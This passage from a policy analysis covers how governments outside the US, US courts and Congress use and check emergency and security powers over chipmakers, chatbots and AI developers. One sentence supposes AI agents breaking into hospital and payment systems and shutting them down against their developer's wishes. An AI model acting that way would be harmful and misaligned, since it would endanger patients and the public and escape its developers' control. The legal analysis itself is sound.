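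## Emergency and security powers outside the United States

Many other countries have emergency and security laws as broad as the American ones, but few of them host a company that trains frontier models. Their governments have therefore used these laws mainly on chipmakers, company takeovers, and the apps and chatbots that their residents use.

### The Dutch order on Nexperia

Nexperia, a former Philips business based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has controlled it since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut, package and test the chips.

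On 18 September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry first received reports that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and know-how to a foreign company he controlled. He also reportedly planned to close or shrink the European sites. The economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order on 30 September, according to the timeline in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025).

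He used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since it became law in 1952. Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), the original text, lets a minister give orders to anyone holding goods if the minister judges this necessary to keep the goods available in a war, a threat of war or related extraordinary circumstances. The minister can forbid or require changes to the goods, their location or their use. The state must compensate holders for their losses, and anyone who deliberately disobeys faces up to two years in prison. The original text requires no vote in parliament and sets no end date for an order.

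The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's announcement of 12 October, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), said that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm the business or Europe's chip supply, but that normal production could continue. Europe was not at war and its car factories still had chips, so Karremans was relying on a broad reading of the Act, under which a minister may act now to keep production available for a future emergency.

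The timing of the Dutch order raised questions about American influence. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) notes that on the same day, the United States published a rule extending its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Wingtech had been on the list since December 2024. Karremans told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country, and according to his timeline, he informed Washington and Beijing only after issuing the order.

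China responded on 4 October by requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. By 19 November, China was granting licences again, and Karremans suspended his order after 50 days. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of production equipment or know-how between its sites, according to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

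A separate court case has had a more lasting effect. On 1 October, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang the next day, and after a hearing it put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. In February 2026 it kept these measures and ordered an investigation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in the decision. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a member of the Volt party asked whether the 1952 Act would have been enough without the court. The Act alone probably would not have been enough for long, because the minister gave in to the need for chips, and the court's measures protected the company after that.

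By late 2026 Nexperia had split in two. Its Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025, and a court in Dongguan has since frozen about $318 million of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Wingtech is suing there for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that in November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw those claims or face penalties of up to €300 million, and that Wingtech said it would appeal. Nexperia has started its own $2 billion lawsuit in Amsterdam. The court-appointed managers have proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and only a minority stake in the rest, which Wingtech calls expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations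 in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

A Dutch minister could use the same Act to stop a data-centre operator or chip company from moving machines abroad. The Act is poorly suited to an order to switch off a dangerous model, because it exists to keep goods available. The US Defense Production Act has a similar weakness. China's response shows that a country that controls one stage of a supply chain can quickly make such an order expensive.

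### Company deals in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review, change, block or undo deals that give someone control of a company or an asset. Buyers must get approval before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. A deal completed without that approval has no legal effect. Officials have 30 working days to screen a notified deal, and a full review can add another 75 or more. Ministers can also examine deals that nobody notified, generally for up to five years after completion.

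Nexperia was also involved in the best-known case under this Act. It took full ownership of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, in July 2021. In November 2022, more than sixteen months later, the government ordered it to sell at least 86% of the factory. Nexperia later sold the factory to the American company Vishay. Orders do not always take that long, but during a slow review of a completed deal, the buyer has the factory and its know-how.

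The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 defines assets to include software, source code and algorithms. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could probably treat a licence for a model's weights the same way. But they can intervene only when there is a deal. Google bought the AI developer DeepMind in 2014, before the period the Act covers, and the Act gives ministers no power to make DeepMind delay a model it has trained itself.

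### Orders that stop a service

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to take a leading chatbot offline. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities ban processing temporarily or permanently. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

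Italy could act alone because OpenAI then had no main office in the EU. The company has since made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's authority now normally takes the lead. Italy could still act alone in exceptional circumstances, but only for up to three months.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. It asked the company about its data practices on 28 January 2025 and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data two days later. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. OpenAI had changed its product so it could return to the Italian market, but a company that denies the regulator's authority has less reason to negotiate.

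South Korea took a softer approach under its Personal Information Protection Act. Its privacy commission questioned DeepSeek at the end of January 2025 and then advised the company to suspend its app while it fixed its practices. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February, though existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

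India's power is broader because it does not depend on how a company handles data. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 lets the central government order intermediaries, such as internet providers and app stores, to block public access to online information. The grounds include national security, defence and public order. In an emergency, a senior official can order a block before hearing from the company, but a committee must consider the order within 48 hours.

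On 29 June 2020, two weeks after a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers, India's government blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. TikTok, which had about 200 million users in India, disappeared from the country's app stores within a day. By the end of November the government had blocked more than 200 apps. When TikTok's website briefly became reachable in August 2025, officials said they had not lifted the ban.

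India blocked TikTok in a day, while Trump's 2020 orders against the app failed in court. India's Information Technology Act has no equivalent of IEEPA's exception for informational materials, and the Indian Supreme Court had upheld section 69A of the Act in 2015. Officials could use that section to block a foreign chatbot just as quickly, but not to stop people from using model weights they had already downloaded.

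### General emergency laws

The powers above work without a declared emergency. Other laws give governments much wider powers once an event meets a legal definition.

| Law | What counts as an emergency | Who approves | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Serious damage, or a threat of it, to human welfare or the environment, or to security through war or terrorism | Ministers act by regulation; both Houses of Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving it | After 30 days, but ministers can make new regulations |
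| Article 122 of the EU treaty | Severe economic difficulties, especially in the supply of products | The Council (national ministers), usually by a weighted majority, on a proposal from the European Commission | The treaty sets no date |
| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | An exceptional, sudden event that severely disrupts free movement or supply chains | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | After six months, renewable for up to six months at a time |
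| Canada's Emergencies Act, public welfare emergency | A disaster such as a flood, disease or accident that the provinces cannot handle | The cabinet; it must ask both Houses to confirm within seven sitting days | After 90 days, unless extended |
| Canada's Emergencies Act, public order emergency | A threat to Canada's security serious enough to be a national emergency | The same | After 30 days, unless extended |

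Whether an AI incident would qualify as an emergency depends mostly on whether it has already done harm. If AI agents broke into hospital and payment systems and shut them down, the British definition would clearly cover it, since it includes disruption to health services, communications and the supply of money. Ministers would also have to show that the need was urgent and that existing laws were inadequate or too slow. Their regulations could then do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, such as closing a data centre or requisitioning its machines. But no government has used this part of the Civil Contingencies Act, even during COVID-19.

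Canada could declare the same incident a public welfare emergency if it counted as an accident. If someone had deliberately directed the agents, the government would more likely need to declare a public order emergency, which relies on the definition of security threats in the law governing Canada's intelligence service. That definition includes sabotage but assumes human conspirators, so it fits poorly if the agents acted against their developer's wishes.

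The EU laws would help less. Article 122 could support aid to a member state or measures to secure supplies. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, mainly keeps goods, services and workers moving across borders. It lets the Commission ask companies to prioritise certain orders but gives it no general power to ban dangerous products. It also excludes semiconductors, which have their own crisis rules under the EU Chips Act.

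If tests showed that an unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody had misused it, British ministers would have to argue that an emergency was "about to occur". That would be difficult if the developer had agreed to keep the model private, and much easier if a thief had just copied the weights. A Canadian government would face the same problem in showing that an accident was imminent, and the EU would have no supply shortage to address. These laws would therefore be least useful to a government worried about future harm at the stage when stopping a model would do the most good.

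The EU has used Article 122 more loosely than its wording suggests. The Council used it for emergency energy measures in 2022, and in December 2025 to keep Russian state assets frozen without a unanimous renewal every six months. A determined majority in the Council might find an economic reason to use it for AI, but would risk a lawsuit. The European Parliament sued the Council in 2025 for using the article to set up defence loans without a parliamentary vote.

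### Canada's 2022 declaration in court

Canada's government used the Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February 2022, after truck drivers and other opponents of COVID-19 rules occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. It declared a public order emergency, banned some gatherings and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151 on 21 February, and the government revoked it two days later.

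The Act requires an inquiry after every emergency. In 2023 the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal threshold, though the judge who led it said he reached this view reluctantly. In January 2024, however, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled on four lawsuits and held that the declaration was unreasonable (Mach 2026, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*). The government had stressed the economic damage from the blockades, but the statutory definition required a threat of serious violence or something comparable. Police had also used ordinary powers to reopen the busiest blocked crossing, the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit, the day before the declaration.

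On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the result. It also found that the system for sharing financial information and freezing accounts breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches (JURIST, *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable*, 2026). The government won some of its constitutional arguments, as its lawyers at McCarthy Tétrault (2026) point out. On the day of the ruling, a spokesman said the government was still deciding what to do next (Bronskill, 2026).

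The ruling is unusual because judges in countries with English-style legal systems have generally deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) calls this "reflexive deference". A Canadian cabinet that declared an emergency over AI would now need evidence for each part of the definition. A declaration based on a forecast of a model's abilities would be much harder to defend than the convoy declaration, which responded to actual border closures.

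### Parliaments, time limits and judges

A US president can declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress, and can renew it every year. Britain and Canada require their parliaments to confirm an emergency within days or weeks. This check is stricter on paper, but a prime minister usually controls a majority in the elected house, so a vote there may do little to restrain the government. When Canada's government declared an emergency in 2022, it lacked a majority, but a smaller party supplied the votes it needed.

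The narrower powers look much more like the American ones. Karremans, British ministers reviewing a takeover, the Garante and Indian officials all acted without asking a parliament first. Indian blocks and orders under the UK investment law can also last indefinitely, although British ministers must keep theirs under review. A government that wants to restrict an AI company for more than a few weeks therefore has good reason to look for one of these powers before declaring an emergency.

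Courts differ in what they examine and how soon they rule. The Canadian judges ruled on whether an emergency had existed, whereas the American judges who blocked the CDC's eviction ban and the workplace vaccine rule asked only whether the statutes allowed those measures. The American rulings came while the measures still mattered, but the first Canadian ruling came almost two years after the emergency ended, and the appeal ruling almost four. Baker McKenzie notes that challenging a ministerial order in the Netherlands does not suspend it. Indian blocking orders are confidential, which makes it harder for users to find out what to challenge.

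### What a country without frontier developers can reach

A country can control any data centre on its territory, because police can enforce orders there and the operator needs local land, electricity and permits. The country could stop a training run the same way it could stop any other use of the building. The developer could then move its files to another country and continue, so this power works best where several host countries cooperate or the developer has nowhere else with enough chips. Some governments have also begun to use older trade laws. In July 2025 Malaysia, under American pressure over resale to China, used a catch-all clause in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to require permits for exporting or re-routing American AI chips.

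The Netherlands has considerable influence over chip equipment because ASML, based in Veldhoven, is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it needs Dutch export licences to sell them to China. Licensing decisions affect which countries can make AI chips years from now, but they do nothing about a model that is already running.

The United States is trying to take over part of its allies' power to control exports of chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, calls for Washington and its allies to agree on new controls, and would impose American rules on the allies if they did not. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the bill went far too far and asked how the EU could shield itself, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He also complained that the Americans were sending high-end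 AI chips to China while restricting their allies' sales. China provides about 20% of the revenue of the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Sjoerdsma thought the bill had a good chance of passing because its sponsors had attached it to the annual defense budget.

The main power available to most governments is control over access to customers in their country. A government can fine a chatbot company, block its service or make it change its product, as Italy did. The EU added to its existing powers with the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Regulators of large markets have more influence, because a developer may leave a small one. No government can use market access to stop a developer from training and running a model only inside the United States.

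Foreign governments also have little say when the US government cuts off access to an AI system. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 affected users abroad as well as Americans. A Dutch minister can order a company to keep its goods in the Netherlands, but none of the powers described here would have let a European government restore a service that ran on American servers.

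## How courts review these uses of power

A US court that hears a challenge to an executive measure asks four questions, usually in this order: whether the plaintiff has standing to sue, whether a statute allows what the government did, whether officials followed the required procedure, and whether the act violates the Constitution. A plaintiff with standing needs to win on only one of the other three. Judges usually prefer to decide a case on the statute rather than the Constitution.

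### Who can sue, and where

A plaintiff needs "standing" to sue, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and a court could remedy. A company that receives a government order nearly always has it. A customer may have it too, as Legion LegalTech probably did when its programmers lost access to Fable 5.

Standing is much harder to show when officials persuade a company to act than when they order it to. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing because they had not shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June 2026, when OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, would have had the same problem, because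 OpenAI might have staged the release anyway.

The plaintiff also has to sue in the right court. Learning Resources, a toy company, won its challenge to Trump's tariffs before a trial judge in Washington, D.C. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling bears the company's name, but the justices ordered its case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. The government still lost because five other small businesses and 12 states had sued in that court.

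### From the steel mills to *Loper Bright*

President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 because steelworkers were about to strike. The DPA then contained a procedure for taking property, but government lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis, and Truman relied on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him 55 days later in *Youngstown*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Justice Jackson put the seizure in the category where presidential power is weakest, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to handle strikes.

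A president who simply ordered a developer to stop training a model would face the same objection. Officials have therefore usually cited a statute for their AI measures, and the argument is now about what the statute means.

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, a judge who found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judge preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it. Commerce's apparent view in June 2026, that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, meets neither condition because it came eight years after the export-control statute and contradicted the department's own published guidance.

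*Loper Bright* does not cancel discretion that Congress expressly granted, as it did in the DPA's allocation provision. In an allocation case, a judge would ask how far the grant extends and whether the president stayed within it, not whether the conditions he imposed were wise.

### Major questions

The Supreme Court has required more than a plausible reading of a statute to support very large claims of power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to shift electricity generation away from coal nationwide. The Court held that an agency claiming this much power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Judges become suspicious when the economic stakes are huge, when the agency has found a new power in an old law, when the provision is obscure, or when Congress has repeatedly declined to grant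 the same power. The Court used similar reasoning to block the CDC's eviction ban, the workplace vaccine rule, and, in 2023, Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

### The tariff ruling

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. Under IEEPA, he put a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with some exemptions. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On 20 February 2026, six U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that those words do not authorize tariffs.

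The six agreed that the text of IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. IEEPA lists nine verbs, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The same clause of IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional. Justice Elena Kagan added that the nine verbs apply to 11 kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and that, leaving aside the disputed power to regulate imports, none of them raises revenue.

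The majority split evenly over the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied it. He noted that no president had imposed a tariff under IEEPA in nearly fifty years, and that the government valued the resulting trade deals at up to $15 trillion. He refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He also refused an exemption for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the government conceded that a president has no peacetime tariff power of his own. Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, declined to use the doctrine because she thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

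Roberts's two allies, Gorsuch and Barrett, disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly when it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it as common sense about how people read a law, and would accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to delegate.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs have always been a normal way to regulate imports. An appeals court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under the same words in an older law, and Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years after that ruling. He also found it odd that a president could ban every Chinese import but could not impose a one-dollar tariff on any of them. The majority replied that a ban raises no money, and that a single, expressly limited ruling by a specialist court could not have settled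 the meaning of the phrase. The majority has the better argument on the constitutional point, though the history Kavanaugh cites makes the case closer than the six-to-three vote suggests.

### What it implies for AI

The Court said it was not deciding how far "regulate" extends beyond tariffs. Banning or licensing a foreign AI service is close to what IEEPA's other verbs describe, so the ruling does little to help a company like DeepSeek. Its better defense is still the exception for informational materials, which courts relied on to block the TikTok orders. The ruling would stop a president from using IEEPA to put a levy on Americans' subscriptions to foreign chatbots.

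The Supreme Court's tariffs ruling may matter more as a guide to how judges respond when officials put an old, general word to a new and very large use. Mondaq's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* argues that challengers to sanctions and export restrictions can now invoke the major questions doctrine, and that a long history of not using a power counts against the government. Commerce had never restricted access to a hosted model before June 2026, so challengers could cite that history against a similar order.

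A developer fighting an export order can't count on five votes for the doctrine. Only three justices applied it in the tariff case, three others reject its use in foreign affairs, and the remaining three have objected to it in general. The developer would do better to argue that the ordinary meaning of "export" does not cover a chatbot's answer.

Gorsuch's vote would depend on whether the president was using his own power or Congress's. He accepts that the doctrine may be weaker where the Constitution gives the president some authority of his own, such as command of the armed forces. An analysis on Lawfare applies his framework to civilian export controls and foreign investment review. Control of foreign commerce belongs to Congress, so his exception would probably protect a limit on civilian sales of AI less than a limit on a model the military was using in combat.

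The votes change in a purely domestic case. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito all joined *West Virginia*, so up to six justices might demand clear authorization if a president used the DPA to license all frontier training. A reporting rule as easy to follow as the one BIS proposed in 2024 would be much less likely to trigger the major questions doctrine.

### Procedure and the foreign-affairs exemption

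The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual public-comment process and lets courts cancel decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained. The Act exempts rules from that process to the extent that they involve a "military or foreign affairs function". Some appeals courts read this exemption narrowly and ask officials to show that public comment would have clearly undesirable consequences abroad.

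Congress went further for export controls, exempting decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from both the usual rulemaking steps and the usual court review. A company challenging an is-informed letter has to show that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statute, not just that it gave poor reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing supplier argued that Commerce had clearly exceeded its statute by putting it on the Entity List, and the D.C. Circuit thought the argument unlikely to succeed because any error was not obvious enough. Anthropic would have had strong arguments about the word "export", but it would have had to show more than that its reading was better.

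Steps written into a particular statute can still matter, as they did in Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon.

### Deference on security

Judges defer to the executive more readily on facts and predictions than on the meaning of a law. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. The Court wrote that Congress may leave a president more discretion abroad than at home. Justice Gorsuch reads the case narrowly because the statute covered one class of goods and two countries. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court would not let a civil-service board review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance.

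The Anthropic cases show how much depends on a judge's willingness to test the facts. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a theoretical ability to change the model was enough for the D.C. Circuit, whereas Judge Lin looked for evidence to support the same fear and found little.

Courts defer least to the government when Congress has forbidden the act or when officials appear to be punishing someone. Most constitutional claims over AI have concerned free speech and the right to a hearing. Motive matters in retaliation cases, so an official's angry public post can hurt the government's case more than a sparse written record.

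### Orders that end before the lawsuit does

| Measure | How long it lasted | What happened in court |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting demands under the DPA | About a year from the first survey | No lawsuit |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Four months before Commerce stopped enforcing it | No ruling |
| Ban on federal use of Anthropic's products | 27 days | Blocked 17 days after Anthropic sued; final judgment after 171 days |
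| Section 4713 designation of Anthropic | Nine months so far | Upheld 200 days after Anthropic sued; rehearing request filed |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | A customer sued on day 11 and later dropped its claims |

The full judgments in Anthropic's two cases took about ten times as long as the entire export order lasted. A preliminary injunction is much faster, but a judge can refuse one, as the D.C. Circuit did, or suspend a ruling during an appeal. Two courts found Trump's tariffs unlawful in 2025, but pauses in those rulings kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The broadest tariffs, which Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* dates to April 2025, therefore lasted about ten months. The customs agency expects to refund roughly $166 billion, according to Notice & Comment's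 *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*. A refund makes up for much of the harm of an illegal tax, but a developer that loses its lead over a rival during an illegal shutdown would find it much harder to recover anything.

When officials withdraw an order, a court will often dismiss the lawsuit as "moot" because nothing is left to decide. But the government can't end a case by stopping the challenged conduct unless it shows that it is not reasonably likely to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his suit over the no-fly list although the government had taken his name off it. Courts can also rule on an act that is too brief to review in time and likely to affect the same plaintiff again. In a 2016 contracting case, the Supreme Court treated two years as too brief.

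Legion could have tried both arguments, and Emil Michael's later promise to use export controls on uncooperative companies would have helped its case. But a customer whose service has been restored has little reason to keep paying lawyers. The company under the order may also prefer to comply and negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

Anthropic's remaining case may last well into 2027 if the full D.C. Circuit agrees to hear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases do not show how often the court has let such rulings stand.

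### Which measures are likely to survive

Courts are most likely to uphold a measure that does something familiar under a statute that plainly describes it. Examples include a licence requirement for shipping chips, a one-time industry survey and a security test for software that an agency is buying. Officials also improve their chances if they record their evidence before announcing a decision, follow the steps in the statute and restrict no more than the danger requires. The Pentagon fell short on most of these points in court in San Francisco but won in Washington under a more loosely worded law, so the choice of statute can matter more than the other factors.

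A DPA order to retrain or pause a model, an emergency ban on a chatbot, or a licence requirement for publishing weights would be much easier to challenge in court. Each would use an old power in a new way, and the last two would also affect speech. The June export order had a weak basis in the statute's text but was hard to challenge, because the statute limits court review and the order ended within weeks.

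## How Congress checks emergency and expiring powers

Congress can end an emergency, let a law expire, withhold money, cancel a regulation or make officials explain themselves in public. Several of these steps need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so a president can often keep a measure that most members oppose. Expiry dates reverse this advantage, because the president then needs Congress to renew the law.

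### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also set a procedure for new ones. The president must publish the declaration and name the statutes he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. Every six months, each house is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending it. But no law defines an emergency, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out.

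The 1976 Act originally let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without involving the president. The Supreme Court made this unworkable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after his student visa expired, and the House of Representatives voted alone to reverse their decision, as a statute allowed. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to fit the ruling, so the president can now veto a resolution ending his own emergency. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain the veto.

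Congress ignored its six-monthly duty for more than forty years, and nothing happens if it does. Members began forcing votes in 2019:

| Emergency | Votes to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Border wall, 2019 | House 245–182, Senate 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him |
| COVID-19, 2023 | House 229–197, Senate 68–23 | Biden signed it |
| Energy, February 2025 | Senate 47–52 | Failed |
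| Tariffs on Canada, April 2025 | Senate 51–48 | No House vote that year |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2025 | Senate 49–49 | Failed |
| Tariffs on Brazil, Canada and the world, October 2025 | Senate 52–48, 50–46 and 51–47 | No House vote that year |
| Tariffs on Canada, February 2026 | House 219–211 | The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs nine days later |

The House did not vote on the tariff emergencies in 2025 because its Republican leaders had kept the Act's deadlines for a vote from running. The deadlines are set in calendar days, and in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count toward them. In February 2026, a few Republicans joined Democrats to defeat another extension of that rule. The only successful vote to end an emergency, on COVID-19, ended it a month before Biden was going to.

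The oldest emergency on the Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, is the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979, which Trump last renewed in November 2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force, though other published counts run from 43 to 51. The emergencies in force include those declared over foreign hacking in 2015 and foreign technology in 2019, which supported the cloud and supply-chain measures on AI. Presidents of both parties have renewed those two without needing a vote in Congress.

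### Proposals to reverse the default

The best-known proposed reform is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. Under the bill, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and Congress would have to approve each yearly renewal. Opponents could then end an emergency with a majority in one house instead of two-thirds of both. Rand Paul, another Republican senator, later wrote a similar bill. Congressional committees have approved bills of this kind with votes from both parties, but none has become law.

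Supporters argue that 30 days is long enough to deal with a sudden crisis, after which the president has time to persuade Congress. Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump has used emergency powers more than his predecessors did and that Congress and the courts must restrain him. A Congress loyal to the president might approve everything he sent, but its members would at least have to vote.

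These bills would change little for AI, because they mostly leave the present rules in place for emergencies that rest only on IEEPA. The usual reason for this exception is that sanctions on a country like Iran need to last for years. A president could still ban a foreign AI service under the 2019 emergency and renew that emergency every May without Congress. A separate 2025 bill, the Trade Review Act, would have made new tariffs lapse after 60 days unless Congress approved them. No equivalent limit on technology bans has advanced as far.

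### The expiry date in the Defense Production Act

Most of the DPA expires on a date set by section 717, and the president cannot extend it without a new statute. The powers that expire include priority orders, allocations, subsidies and the section 705 power that Biden used to demand reports from AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) identifies four sections that do not expire. They cover limits on wage and price controls, legal protection for companies that obey DPA orders, voluntary agreements between competitors, and the review of foreign investments. AI developers could therefore still use an approved safety agreement after the rest of the Act lapsed.

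Congress has renewed DPA provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, which works out at about once every 17 months. In the past 40 years the Act has lapsed at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The recent history is a series of short extensions:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Missed the date; revived the powers in mid-November |
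| 30 January 2026 | Moved the date in the December 2025 defense act |
| 30 September 2026 | Moved the date in a stopgap funding law |
| 11 December 2026 | The current deadline |

During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The law firm thinks they could arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the DPA on 24 February 2026. If Congress had not moved the expiry date in December, the priority power would have expired in January, 25 days before the threat.

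As of 4 December 2026, the expiring parts of the DPA are in force for one more week. Section 2004 of the stopgap law extended them from 30 September to 11 December and changed nothing else in the Act, according to the text published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The annual defense bill, which Congress has passed 65 years in a row, could carry another extension, as it did a year earlier. Congress might also pass another stopgap running into January or March, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

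### What the renewal bill would change

The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would extend the powers to 30 September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none on 15 April 2026, but the Senate still had no matching bill in mid-August.

The bill's most important limit is on priority orders. The president can now use Title I when he "deems" it necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A determined president could still issue an order, since he can declare a national emergency by signing a document, but he would have to do so publicly and connect the order to that emergency. The existing emergencies over foreign hackers and foreign technology would fit badly with an order to an American developer that refused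 a contract term, so Hegseth would probably have needed a new declaration.

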